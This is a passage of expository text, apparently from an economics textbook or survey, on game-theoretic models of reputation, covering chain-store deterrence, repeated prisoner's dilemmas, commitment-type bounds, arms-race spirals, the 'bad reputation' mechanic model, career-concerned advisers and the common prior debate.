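Unlike in the trust game, where the malicious party is the imitator, in the chain-store game an ordinary player imitates the aggressive one, so aggression is weak evidence of malice. With five or more rivals left, both types would fight, so a rival who saw a fight should still put only a 10% probability on the chain being tough. The rival should stay out anyway, because a weak chain protecting its reputation does as much damage as a tough one.

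The weak chain fights only because a single act of sharing would convince all later rivals that it is weak. Kreps and Wilson write that reputation seems to be more powerful when it is easier to destroy. The chain must also care enough about the future. If it values a payoff in the next town at less than 1/(a + 1) of the same payoff now, a weak chain shares as soon as a rival enters. With a = 2, the threshold is one third.

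The result also depends on how rivals would interpret an unexpected fight. Suppose there are two towns and the chain is tough with probability 2/3. In one equilibrium, the first rival enters and even a tough chain shares, because the second rival would see a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude such equilibria by requiring that fighting never make a chain look weaker than sharing would. Under this requirement, the equilibrium in the table is essentially the only one.

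### Fighting one rival to deter others

Economists had often dismissed predatory pricing as irrational, because a firm loses money driving out one rival and may soon face another. Milgrom and Roberts answered that predatory pricing can still be rational if it deters other rivals, even if the firm never recovers its losses from fighting the first rival or drives that rival out.

In one model of a chain store facing rivals in a series of markets, every chain would do better to share any one market than to fight for it, but rivals allow for a small chance that the chain follows a fixed rule, either always to fight or always to share. Chains also differ in what a fight costs them, and rivals differ in what they could earn elsewhere. As the chance that the chain follows either rule approaches zero, the probability that a fight occurs also approaches zero, but the probability that a fight would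 deter later rivals does not.

The threat can therefore work in markets where nobody ever sees a price war, which makes the theory hard to check against the price wars that did happen. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used against new competitors in the early twentieth century, and the price wars between Folger's and Maxwell House coffee in the eastern United States. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the firms in the shipping cases meant to deter later entrants.

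### Cooperation until near the end

Ordinary players can also imitate a cooperative type. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 1. If they play a known number of rounds, Selten's argument applies again. Both defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and they defect throughout. In experiments, however, people often cooperate for many rounds of this game.

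Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explain cooperation by a small probability p that one player, Ann, can only play Tit-for-Tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the last move of the other player, Bob. If Ann is an ordinary player and defects before Bob does, he knows that she is not playing Tit-for-Tat, and both defect for the rest of the game. She gains at most 1.5 from that first defection and nothing afterwards.

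If Ann keeps playing Tit-for-Tat, Bob has good reason to cooperate. With probability at least p, she will return his cooperation in every remaining round, so his expected payoff grows with the number of rounds left. Hers stays close to his, because a Tit-for-Tat player never falls more than one betrayal behind. With enough rounds left, her expected payoff from imitating Tit-for-Tat exceeds 1.5, so she does so with certainty.

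Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. With these payoffs, the players cooperate in any equilibrium as long as more than 7/p + 3 rounds remain, unless another equilibrium is better for both of them. If p is 10%, that is 73 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds they cooperate for at least the first 927. The actual number of rounds with a defection may be much lower. For example, if one player is certain to use Tit-for-Tat (p is 100%), the formula gives 10 rounds, although Bob would defect only in the last one.

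The effect depends on which unusual type is possible, as well as on how probable it is. Suppose Ann might enjoy mutual cooperation and Bob is known to be ordinary. Bob will defect in the last round, so Ann will too, even if she enjoys mutual cooperation, and backward induction again rules out cooperation in every earlier round. If each might enjoy mutual cooperation, they may cooperate until the last few rounds, but there is also an equilibrium in which they never cooperate. In the chain-store game, a small chance that the chain always shares has no effect.

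Cooperation can arise even when the players know each other's types. Suppose Bob knows that Ann is not limited to Tit-for-Tat, but she isn't sure that he knows. She will imitate Tit-for-Tat, hoping to deceive him, and he will act as if deceived because he gains from the cooperation. Chain stores can benefit from the same kind of uncertainty. Every rival may know that the chain is weak and still stay out, because each expects the chain to fight in order to deter other rivals who might not know.

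### How many doubters a patient player can face

These results depend on a last round and on one particular unusual type. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) proves a more general result. A long-lived player meets an endless series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. The long-lived player's Stackelberg action is the one it would most like to commit to in public, given how opponents would respond. In the chain-store game, that action is to fight. Suppose the prior includes a commitment type that always takes the Stackelberg action. Then, in every Nash equilibrium, an ordinary long-lived player who is patient enough earns almost as much as if it could make that commitment.

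Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, give the example of a firm that chooses between high and low effort while each customer chooses between a customised and a standard product:

| | Customer buys customised | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes high effort | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
| Firm makes low effort | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

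A customer prefers the customised product if she thinks high effort is more than 50% likely. In a single deal, the firm always earns more from low effort, so she buys the standard product and the firm earns 1. If the deals repeat forever and the firm is known to be ordinary, a patient firm might earn any average between 1 and 2, depending on the equilibrium.

Now suppose that 1% of firms are committed to high effort, and that an ordinary firm copies them in every deal. A customer who still buys the standard product must think high effort is at most 50% likely. When the firm chooses high effort anyway, Bayes' rule divides the probability that it is committed by the probability she had given to high effort, which at least doubles it. Starting at 1%, it can double six times, to 64%, but a seventh doubling would take it above 100%. So at most six customers can buy the standard product, whatever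 the equilibrium and whatever other types the prior includes.

In general, the number of opponents who fail to give the best reply to the commitment type is at most

log(prior) / log(critical belief)

The critical belief is the probability opponents must assign to the action before they are sure to respond as the long-lived player wants. Here it is 50%. For a prior of 1%, the formula gives 6.6, so the number is below seven.

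Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, derives a bound on payoffs from this. In the worst case for a firm that copies the committed type, the doubters come first, and the firm earns 0 from each of them and 2 from everyone afterwards. If there are K doubters and a payoff in the next period is worth d times the same payoff now, the firm's average payoff is 2 × dᴷ. The firm must earn at least this much in any equilibrium, since it could always copy the committed type.

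| Prior of the committed type | Most doubters possible | Guaranteed average, d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 | d = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| One in a million | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

The firm can always earn 1 by making low effort, so a guarantee below 1 doesn't help it. A more patient firm faces just as many doubters, but the periods it spends on them matter less. The number of doubters grows only logarithmically as the prior probability of the committed type falls, so a patient firm loses little even when that type is a thousand times rarer.

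Wolitzky stresses that customers need only come to believe that the firm will act as if it were committed, not that it is committed. If all ordinary firms made high effort, customers would learn nothing from seeing high effort, and the probability that the firm is committed would stay at 1% forever, but they would still buy the customised product. The theorem also doesn't require the firm to make high effort in every period, because another plan may be even more profitable.

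### Opponents who stay away or look ahead

The argument holds only if the doubters see the action they doubted. In the example, customers learn the firm's effort whichever product they buy. Mailath and Samuelson also describe a game in which the customer first decides whether to buy, and nobody sees the firm's effort if she doesn't. This game has an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys, even though the firm may be committed to high effort. Each customer expects an ordinary firm to choose low effort, and because nobody buys, no later customer sees evidence otherwise.

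The running example has the same structure, because a user who declines learns nothing about the counterparty. An honest counterparty may therefore never begin to build a reputation, since users who doubt it decline. The chain store can build a reputation for toughness, because a rival who doubts that it will fight enters, and the chain can then fight.

The relationship must also last long enough. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that one side's actions can end early, as when a currency attack brings down the central bank. If the game is likely to end before opponents stop doubting the long-lived player, that player may never recover what it gave up to build a reputation.

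The theorem can also fail if the opponent is a single long-lived player. A short-lived customer cares only about what the firm will do now, but a long-lived one also has to consider how the firm will react to her choice. She may suspect that the firm will behave well only until she starts to trust it and then turn against her. If she never trusts it, she can watch it behave well for years without learning how it would react to her trust. Wolitzky describes ways to restore the result, including noise that occasionally shows her how the firm would react and a commitment type that punishes her for not trusting it.

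When both players are long-lived and equally patient, reputation can fail even if they want the same thing. Wolitzky gives the example of two players who each get 1 if both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise. Each player has a small probability of being committed to that action, yet there are still equilibria in which both earn almost nothing on average.

### Why noise wears reputations away

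In the games so far, opponents see exactly what the long-lived player did. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2002) studies games in which they see only an imperfect signal of it. For example, suppose high effort leads to a good result two times in three and low effort one time in three, and customers see only the results.

Consider a case where a bad result is twice as likely after low effort as after high effort, and customers think there is a 50% chance that the firm is committed to high effort. If they expect an ordinary firm to exert high effort 90% of the time, a bad result lowers the 50% to 47.6%. If they expect it to do so 99% of the time, a bad result lowers it only to 49.8%. The more closely customers expect an ordinary firm to imitate a committed one, the less a single lapse harms its reputation. An ordinary firm will therefore save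 effort now and then, but over a long enough time customers can tell from the results that it exerts less effort than a committed firm would.

Cripps and colleagues prove that if the firm is ordinary, customers eventually become certain of it. The proof requires that every result can follow any level of effort, that results reveal average effort over time, and that an ordinary firm would not exert high effort if customers knew its type. They note that the public also eventually learns the type of Benabou and Laroque's market manipulators. Without noise, a reputation can last forever, because the firm knows that a single lapse would reveal its type.

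The result is compatible with Levine and Fudenberg's because the two concern different periods. In Mailath and Samuelson's version of this example, a firm known to be ordinary makes low effort in every period and earns 1. With any small probability of a committed type, a sufficiently patient firm earns an average of at least 1.75. In some of the same equilibria, the firm almost certainly ends up making low effort forever. Its average payoff is still high because the early periods carry most of the weight. With d = 0.99, the first 100 periods carry 63% of it.

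A user who joins late therefore cannot count on the protection that early users had. Mailath and Samuelson point out that an outsider often doesn't know how old a relationship is. A record of mostly good results may come from a firm that is still building its reputation or from one that is about to use it up.

Reputations can last if uncertainty about the type keeps returning. Wolitzky describes a model in which the firm's type is sometimes redrawn, as might happen when a business changes owners. With a 0.1% chance of a redraw each period and an original prior of 1%, the firm's guarantee at any date is about what it would be with a prior of one in 100,000, the product of the two. This raises the maximum number of doubters from 6 to 16, which hardly matters to a very patient firm.

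A party also builds and loses its reputation repeatedly if users see only the recent past. In another model that Wolitzky describes, users trust a long-lived party more the longer it has gone without exploiting anyone, but they can see only a fixed number of past periods. The party always exploits them once its visible record is clean and then starts to rebuild, so users are most at risk when the record looks best.

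Independent evidence about the firm's type also weakens reputation. Suppose customers see the firm's effort perfectly and also receive a signal of its true type each period, which is correct with a fixed probability. A very patient ordinary firm is still guaranteed an average payoff of about 1.77 if the signal is right 60% of the time, but the guarantee falls to about 1 if it is right 70% of the time. The firm could get that payoff by making low effort.

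### Bluffing on both sides and in several disputes

Kreps and Wilson also studied a single rival that faces the chain in every town and may itself be tough, meaning it gains by entering even if the chain fights. A weak rival now has a reason to enter and endure the fights, hoping the chain will give way. The result is a game of chicken in which each side gives up at a random moment and looks tougher the longer it holds out.

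Suppose that a = 2 and b = 1/2, that each side is tough with probability 10%, and that the towns follow one another so quickly that time is nearly continuous. A weak rival then gives up at once 76% of the time. It has less to gain from fighting than the chain does, because in each town it loses 1/2 for a chance to gain 1/2, while the chain loses 1 for a chance to gain 2. If the rival does not give up at once, the fight can go on until a tenth of the game is left, by which time any weak player has given up. Doubt about both sides can cause a long fight, although doubt about the chain alone prevents almost all fights.

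In bargaining, this kind of contest usually benefits a player who might be tough. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, ask whether this still holds when a player has to defend one reputation in two disputes at once. In their model, a central player bargains separately with two others. Each player may be a commitment type that never gives way, and everyone sees any concession. The central player has the same type in both disputes, so if it gives way in one, the other opponent learns that it is not committed.

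Suppose a company bargains with a large union and a small one, with 100 to divide in each dispute. Whoever gives way gets 30 and the other side gets 70. The company is committed with probability 10%, the large union with probability 20% and the small one with probability 5%. If the disputes were unconnected, the side less likely to be committed in each would give way at once half the time. The company would expect 50 from the small union and 30 from the large one, or 80 in total. When the disputes are linked, it expects only 60.

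The loss arises because the large union, which has the strongest reputation, waits at first. While the company holds out against the small union, it also delays its settlement with the large one, so it is willing to hold out only if the small union is twice as likely as usual to give way at any moment. If the small union is that likely to give way and still holds out, it soon looks committed. It therefore no longer needs to give way at the start to make up for its weaker reputation.

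The small union does better still when more is at stake in the company's dispute with the large union. If that dispute is over 200 instead of 100, the company gives way to both unions at the start with probability 21%, and the small union's expected payoff rises from 30 to 38. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that the same effect may help small creditors who hold out for better terms when a government renegotiates its debts with several groups at once.

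In this model, the central player never gains from the link between the disputes, and it loses when its reputation lies between those of its opponents. If it is at least as likely to be committed as each opponent, the link makes no difference. The loss remains even when commitment is very rare. In the example, the outcome depends only on the ratios between the three priors, so it would be the same if each were a thousand times smaller. Hiding the terms of a settlement may not help. If the large union learns only that the company and the small union have settled, and not who gave way, it still becomes more confident that the company is flexible, and the company may have to give way to the large union at once.

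## How fear of malice changes the behaviour of benign parties

In most of the games so far, a benign party honours trust whatever others suspect, and it loses only the deals that wary users decline. But the fear of malice can also change what benign parties do, and two of them may harm each other. They may arm because each fears the other, or do worse work to avoid looking malicious.

### Arming out of fear

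In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, turned this story into a Bayesian game. Two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons, with these payoffs:

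| | Other state arms | Other state does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| This state arms | −c | µ − c |
| This state does not arm | −d | 0 |

Here c is a state's cost of arming, which only that state knows, µ is the gain from being the only one armed, and d is the loss from being the only one unarmed. A state whose cost is below µ arms whatever the other does. A state whose cost is between µ and d most prefers that neither arms, but will arm if it is sure the other will.

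Suppose that c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and that µ is 0.05. Then 5% of states always arm, and the other 95% would rather that nobody did. A state that expects the other to arm with probability q does best to arm if its own cost is below

(1 − q) × 0.05 + q × d

With d = 1.1 and q = 5%, this comes to 0.1025. States with costs up to 0.1025 therefore arm as a precaution, which raises q to about 10%. At that level, states with costs up to 0.158 arm too, and so on. The table follows this reasoning for two values of d:

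| Rounds of reasoning | States that arm, d = 0.9 | States that arm, d = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 13% | 16% |
| 5 | 21% | 34% |
| 10 | 28% | 71% |
| 14 | 30% | 100% |
| No limit | 33% | 100% |

When d is 0.9, each additional 1% of states that arm frightens another 0.85% into arming, so the increases shrink and the process stops once a third of states have armed. When d is 1.1, each additional 1% frightens another 1.05% into arming, and the process continues until every state arms. States then spend an average of 0.5 on weapons that give them no advantage.

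Baliga and Sjöström prove a general version for cases where d exceeds every possible cost of arming, as it does when d is 1.1. Let F(c) be the share of states with costs below c. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, which they call the multiplier condition, the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium is for all states to arm. This holds however small µ is, as long as it is above zero. If only one state in a thousand would always arm, the reasoning takes 48 rounds instead of 14 to reach the same result. When µ is exactly zero, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody arms.

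The result depends on how costs are distributed. Suppose low costs are rare, so that the share of states with costs below c is c² instead of c. With µ = 0.05 and d = 1.1, 0.25% of states always arm, and there is an equilibrium in which only 0.28% arm. The fear stops spreading because few states have costs just above those of the always-arming ones, though everyone arming is also still an equilibrium. Baliga and Sjöström note that in Kydd's earlier model, which has only greedy and peaceful states, peaceful states have no reason to arm if greedy ones are rare enough.

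This spiral also requires doubt on both sides. If everyone knew one state's cost, and it were at least 0.1025, there would be an equilibrium in which that state stayed unarmed and the other armed only if it belonged to the aggressive 5%. This kind of spiral cannot start in the running example because everyone knows the user's preferences.

### Talk that restores peace

Baliga and Sjöström show that talk between states, such as an arms treaty that no court can enforce, can help even though every state wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. It can help because some states care more about knowing what the other will do than about keeping it unarmed.

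In their equilibrium, both states first announce "Dove" or "Hawk" at the same time. States with the lowest costs of arming and those with high costs say Dove, and those in between say Hawk. If both say Hawk, neither arms. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, the high-cost states stay unarmed and the low-cost ones arm to take advantage of them.

A state in the middle group gains from saying Hawk because it then knows exactly what the other will do and can match it. Its cost of arming is too low to risk being the only one unarmed, and too high to want to arm against everyone. Low-cost states prefer to say Dove because that gives them the best chance of an unarmed opponent. Since the middle group says Hawk, two states that have both said Dove know that fewer nervous types remain who might arm, so fear no longer spreads from one type to the next.

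For d = 1.1, the equations of the model give these results:

| States that always arm | Neither arms, without talk | Neither arms, with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 39% |
| 1% | 0% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 82% |

As the share of always-arming states approaches zero, the probability of peace approaches 100%. When the share is 5%, however, about 27% of states say Dove and then arm if the other says Dove too, so in a third of meetings one side arms against an unarmed opponent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that any equilibrium in which an arms race is not certain must include some betrayals of this kind, since an aggressive state will not reveal itself. They compare these false doves to Hitler, who in 1935 signed a naval accord limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to respect it.

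Unlike the reassuring signals that Kydd studied, these messages do not directly lower the sender's payoff. Their meaning depends entirely on what both sides expect, so there is always another equilibrium in which both ignore the messages and arm. In a third equilibrium, the messages carry information but lead to peace only about half the time, even when aggressive states are extremely rare.

### The honest mechanic

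Benign parties can also do harm by trying to prove that they are benign. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) describe a market in which concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade, whereas the chain store and the high-effort firm benefit from their reputations.

A mechanic serves a series of customers, each of whom comes at most once. Half the cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic and the customer each gain 1 from the right repair and lose 2 from the wrong one. A dishonest mechanic replaces every engine. Customers can see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not whether they were the right ones.

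If the prior probability of dishonesty is 1% and honest mechanics always do the right repair, the first customer expects to gain 0.985. One tune-up proves that a mechanic is honest, since a dishonest one never does any. Each new engine doubles the odds of dishonesty, because a dishonest mechanic is twice as likely to install one. Customers stay away once the probability of dishonesty exceeds two thirds, which takes eight new engines in a row. Only one honest mechanic in 256 would lose customers this way.

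An honest mechanic who has installed seven engines in a row may find that the eighth car needs one too. If he installs it, he gains 1 and never sees another customer. If he does a tune-up instead, he and the customer each lose 2, but he proves his honesty and earns 1 from every later customer. He prefers the tune-up if a payoff in the next period is worth more than 3/4 of the same payoff now.

The eighth customer can predict that an honest mechanic will give her a tune-up whatever her car needs, and that a dishonest one will give her a new engine. Either repair is wrong half the time, so she loses 0.5 on average and stays away. The seventh new engine would then end the business, so the seventh customer stays away for the same reason. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic.

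The size of the prior does not matter. With one dishonest mechanic in a million, the chain is longer but still reaches the first customer. Patience causes the trouble here, although it protects the reputations of firms that make high effort. A less patient mechanic would install the eighth engine and accept the loss of his business, so customers could trust him until then.

The argument assumes that customers always return to a mechanic they know to be honest. Wolitzky (2024, *Reputation in Markets*) explains that without this assumption some customers may come, but an honest mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient. He adds that the result also holds if the dishonest mechanic is a strategic player who profits from replacing engines, rather than one who follows a fixed rule.

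### When reputation is bad

In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify the features of the mechanic's market that cause the collapse. Customers must be able to stay away, and when they do, later customers must learn nothing about how the mechanic would have behaved. Staying away must be the worst thing customers can do to him. Finally, any conduct that attracts customers must sometimes make the mechanic look dishonest, and he must be able to avoid looking dishonest by doing something customers dislike. Ely and colleagues suggest that doctors and stockbrokers can be in the same position.

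The market can survive if enough mechanics are committed to honest repairs and do not care about their reputation. With the payoffs above, if more than a third are of this kind, customers come whatever the other mechanics do. If committed honest and committed dishonest mechanics are both rare, the honest ones help only if they vastly outnumber the dishonest ones, because a strategic mechanic is still tempted to do the wrong repair even when they are present.

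A mechanic can also escape if he can prove his honesty in a way customers like. In this example, a cash gift worth more than 0.5 would make up for the average loss from needless tune-ups, so customers would come even if they expected a needless tune-up. An honest mechanic could give this gift to the first customer, which a dishonest one never does, and repair cars properly from then on.

Reports on whether past repairs were necessary save the market only if they are perfectly accurate. Otherwise an occasional wrong report would make an honest mechanic look dishonest, and he would still want to avoid that. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory* studies customers who see only recent repairs. It finds that a long memory still ruins the market, while a short one prevents the harm only because customers never learn enough to change their decisions. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses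 can be avoided if the customers also have long-run objectives.

It is less clear how often people behave this way. *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (Grosskopf and Sarin, 2010) reports a laboratory test in which reputation was seldom harmful.

### Advisers who shade the truth

An adviser may distort what she says even if nobody can dismiss her, unlike the mechanic, who can lose all his customers. Morris gives the example of a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. She cares only about good policy, but if she gives her honest opinion on Cuba, officials may discount her advice on other questions, so she has a reason to recommend the opposite.

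His model changes the two-round advice game in two ways. The adviser sees only an imperfect signal of whether the right answer is 0 or 1, and a biased adviser replaces the enemy. The biased adviser always wants the receiver to choose as high a number as possible.

Suppose the sign is right three times in four, the receiver is 80% confident that the adviser is good, and biased advisers always recommend 1. If good advisers report honestly, a recommendation of 0 raises the receiver's confidence to 100%, even if the recommendation is wrong. A recommendation of 1 lowers the receiver's confidence to 75% if the recommendation is right and to 50% if it is wrong. An adviser therefore loses reputation by recommending 1 even when she is correct, because biased advisers recommend 1 more often.

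A good adviser who sees a sign for 1 must weigh this loss of reputation against the harm that false advice would do now. In this example the loss is small, and she reports honestly unless the second decision matters about 34 times as much as the first. Above that ratio, honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the receiver learns nothing from the first round of advice.

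Advice becomes completely uninformative because the distortion reinforces itself. When good advisers recommend 0 more often regardless of the evidence, the receiver gives their advice less weight. False advice then does less harm, so good advisers have less reason to avoid it. Biased advisers are also worse off if their advice differs from that of good advisers, so eventually all advisers make the same recommendation whatever the evidence.

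This result requires a bias in a known direction. In Sobel's game, where the malicious adviser is an enemy, telling the truth never hurts a good adviser's reputation, so she can be honest. The evidence must also be impossible to verify. If signals were always right, or if the adviser could prove what she had seen, the receiver could treat a wrong report as a sign of bias, and fear for her reputation would keep the adviser honest. An adviser who disliked lying in itself would also find it easier to distinguish herself from a biased one.

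The receiver may still benefit from paying attention to reputation, which can make biased advisers more honest in the first round and reveal which advisers are biased before the second. Morris shows that either benefit can be the largest effect, and so can the loss from good advisers' distortions. These distortions can also go in different directions. In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) identify circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position to improve their reputation.

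### A known opponent and an uncertain friend

If suspicion makes benign parties behave badly, a user may do better with a counterparty known to be biased than with one who might be. *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2017) develops this argument for voters choosing a politician. The winner will see how serious a situation is and pick one of two policies. A congruent politician shares the voters' preferences, while a biased one favours one of the policies somewhat more than they do. Voters see the policy but not the situation, and the politician wants them to think he is congruent.

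For example, suppose that half of all foreign crises call for military intervention, and that a hawkish president would intervene in all of those and, wrongly, in another 10% of all crises. If everyone knows that he is a hawk, he has no reputation to protect and makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If voters don't know whether the president is a hawk, each intervention makes them more suspicious, because hawks intervene more often. Both types of president therefore intervene less than they would like. If reputation matters enough to them, neither ever intervenes, and both are wrong 50% of the time. If all mistakes are equally bad, voters are better off with the known hawk whenever a president of unknown type would miss more than a fifth of the necessary interventions.

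Voters benefit when politicians care slightly about their reputation. A weak concern restrains biased politicians where their mistakes are most serious, and it distorts the choices of congruent politicians only when the two policies are almost equally good. Kartik and Van Weelden prove that voters' welfare rises as this concern grows, up to a point, and then falls. Whenever voters are unsure whether a politician is biased, a strong enough concern for reputation would make them prefer one they know to be biased.

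When the concern for reputation is strong, a higher prior probability that a politician is congruent, as in a candidate pool with more well-meaning politicians, can therefore produce worse government. A small chance that a politician is congruent makes voters better off than certainty that he is biased. As that chance grows, so does the distortion, and voters become worse off than with a politician they know is biased. Their welfare recovers only when they are nearly sure he is congruent.

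Some biased candidates have a reason to admit their bias, because voters expect a candidate who does so not to distort his decisions afterwards to protect his reputation. In one kind of equilibrium, congruent candidates always say that they share the voters' views, while biased ones sometimes say so and sometimes admit that they do not. Voters are equally willing to elect a candidate who admits bias and one who claims to be congruent, since the latter may be telling the truth but will worry about his reputation. Candidates must value holding office enough to give up a good reputation for a better chance of winning. Compared with uninformative campaigns, this equilibrium makes voters worse off if few candidates are congruent, but better off over a range of higher shares of congruent candidates.

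A known opponent is preferable only if he is still useful. Kartik and Van Weelden point out that the argument fails in Morris's game, where a receiver learns nothing from an adviser he knows is biased, and in the mechanic's market, where customers would never hire a mechanic they knew to be dishonest. In the example of the presidents, the known hawk is still useful because he makes the right decision 90% of the time. The user in the running example gets no such benefit from a counterparty that is certain to betray, and would always prefer one that might be benign.

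## Where the prior comes from and what happens when it is wrong

The games so far start from a prior that both sides know. In the running example, a user trusts at a prior of 9% and declines at 11%, so a small error can reverse the decision. On a large marketplace, the user can estimate p from past sales. But when a government faces a single rival, two of its advisers may read the same files and estimate p at 5% and 20%.

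Mistakes about what the other side believes also matter. In the checking game, suppose the user's prior is 20%, but malicious parties think it is 4%. They expect no checks, so all of them attack, and a user who realises this checks every time and catches them all. If the user's prior is 4% and malicious parties think it is 20%, they attack only a quarter of the time because they expect some checks, though the user never checks. Assuming a common prior rules out both mistakes, and game theorists disagree about whether that assumption is reasonable.

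### The dispute over the common prior

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defended the common prior assumption by contrasting probabilities with tastes. He argued that people consult experts about probabilities and criticise one another for wishful thinking, but don't ask experts what their own tastes should be. People with different information may hold different probabilities, but Aumann saw "no rational basis" for a difference between people who have always had the same information.

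He also had a practical reason, which he illustrated with a game in which the column player loses whatever the row player gains:

| Row player's gain | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee herself 1 by choosing Top, and the column player can hold her to 1 by choosing Left. With a common prior, this is the only equilibrium. Now suppose that both avoid these safe choices, and each player believes that he or she will win 9 with probability 2/3 and lose 9 otherwise. Each expects to win 3, and would expect only 2 from switching to the safe choice, so neither wants to switch. Aumann thought that such beliefs hide the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to study. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the common worry that "anything can happen" without a common prior,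 and looks for results that hold when priors differ.

Aumann proved in 1976 that people with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". Suppose two investigators both start with a 10% probability that a supplier is malicious. One finds a warning sign that is four times as likely from a malicious supplier, and her estimate rises to 31%. The other finds a good reference that is half as likely from a malicious supplier, and his estimate falls to 5%. Once they exchange estimates, each can work out what evidence the other has, and both move to 18%.

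Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, considered this theorem perhaps the best argument against the common prior, because an assumption that makes public disagreement impossible cannot explain why apparently rational people often disagree in public. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that the theorem also requires, for example, that people know what the common prior is and know that everyone updates by Bayes' rule. If one investigator doubts that the other updates correctly, he cannot work out her evidence from her 31%, and they may go on disagreeing. Public disagreement is therefore weak evidence that people started from different priors.

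Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questioned what the prior refers to. It might describe beliefs that the players actually held before they learned their types. In that case, nothing guarantees that they agreed, and they must also have assigned probabilities to their own future choices. Or there may have been no such earlier time, and the prior may be only a compact way of writing down what the players now believe about one another, which makes it unclear what sharing a prior would mean. The second reading fits a hostile government better, since it was never unsure whether it was hostile.

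Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, recounts Aumann's reply, also from 1998, that the earlier stage can be hypothetical because axioms often refer to situations that never existed. Aumann proved that people have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and always hold the same probabilities when they have the same information. Hédoin objects that the second condition just restates the common prior assumption. He adds that people can work out objective odds for a lottery, but the probability of a social event depends on what the people involved believe about one another. He finds it plausible that people share a prior because they belong to the same community and know it. This would support the assumption better for traders on one marketplace than for two hostile governments.

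Hanson (2001) gives another argument for common priors in *Why Common Priors*. If two Bayesians think the process that gave them their priors was equally likely to have given each the other's, their priors must be the same. An adviser who insists on a prior of 5% when her colleague's is 20% must therefore believe that hers came from a better source.

In the repeated trust game, shared experience need not remove differences in priors. While malicious parties imitate benign ones, two users who start with priors of 5% and 15% will still hold them after any number of honest deals. Economists often argue that shared experience will remove such differences, a claim that *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) examines with a model of Bayesian learning.

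### Which types are possible

Two people who agree on p may still disagree about what kinds of malicious party it covers. Suppose that 5% of counterparties are malicious, and the user assumes that all of these betray at every opportunity. After one honest deal, the user's posterior probability of malice falls to zero, so the user accepts a large deal that could gain 10 or lose 990. If the 5% are instead swindlers waiting for the large deal, the posterior should have stayed at 5%, and the user loses 40 on average. Further honest deals cannot correct the mistake, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

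In long games, the outcome can depend almost entirely on which types the model includes. Under the folk theorem, patient players in an endless game can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a counterpart for long games with a known end, in which each player has a tiny probability of being some unusual type. By varying that type, they could support every outcome that the folk theorem allows.

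In Ann and Bob's prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player loses 1. Suppose a theorist wants to support an outcome in which Bob always cooperates and Ann defects every fourth round. Ann then averages 1.125 and Bob 0.5.

Suppose each player has a 1% chance of being a type that follows this schedule until someone departs from it and then defects forever. If an ordinary Bob departs from the schedule, he gains at most 1.5 immediately and nothing afterwards, because both players then defect until the end. If he follows it, he loses at most 2 before Ann departs from it. But there is at least a 1% chance that she will follow it to the end, in which case he gains about 0.5 per remaining round. With 700 or more rounds left, the expected gain from this chance outweighs the 1.5 he gives up and the 2 he might lose. Ann has even more reason to continue. A game of 100,000 rounds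 therefore has an equilibrium in which both follow the schedule for about the first 99,300.

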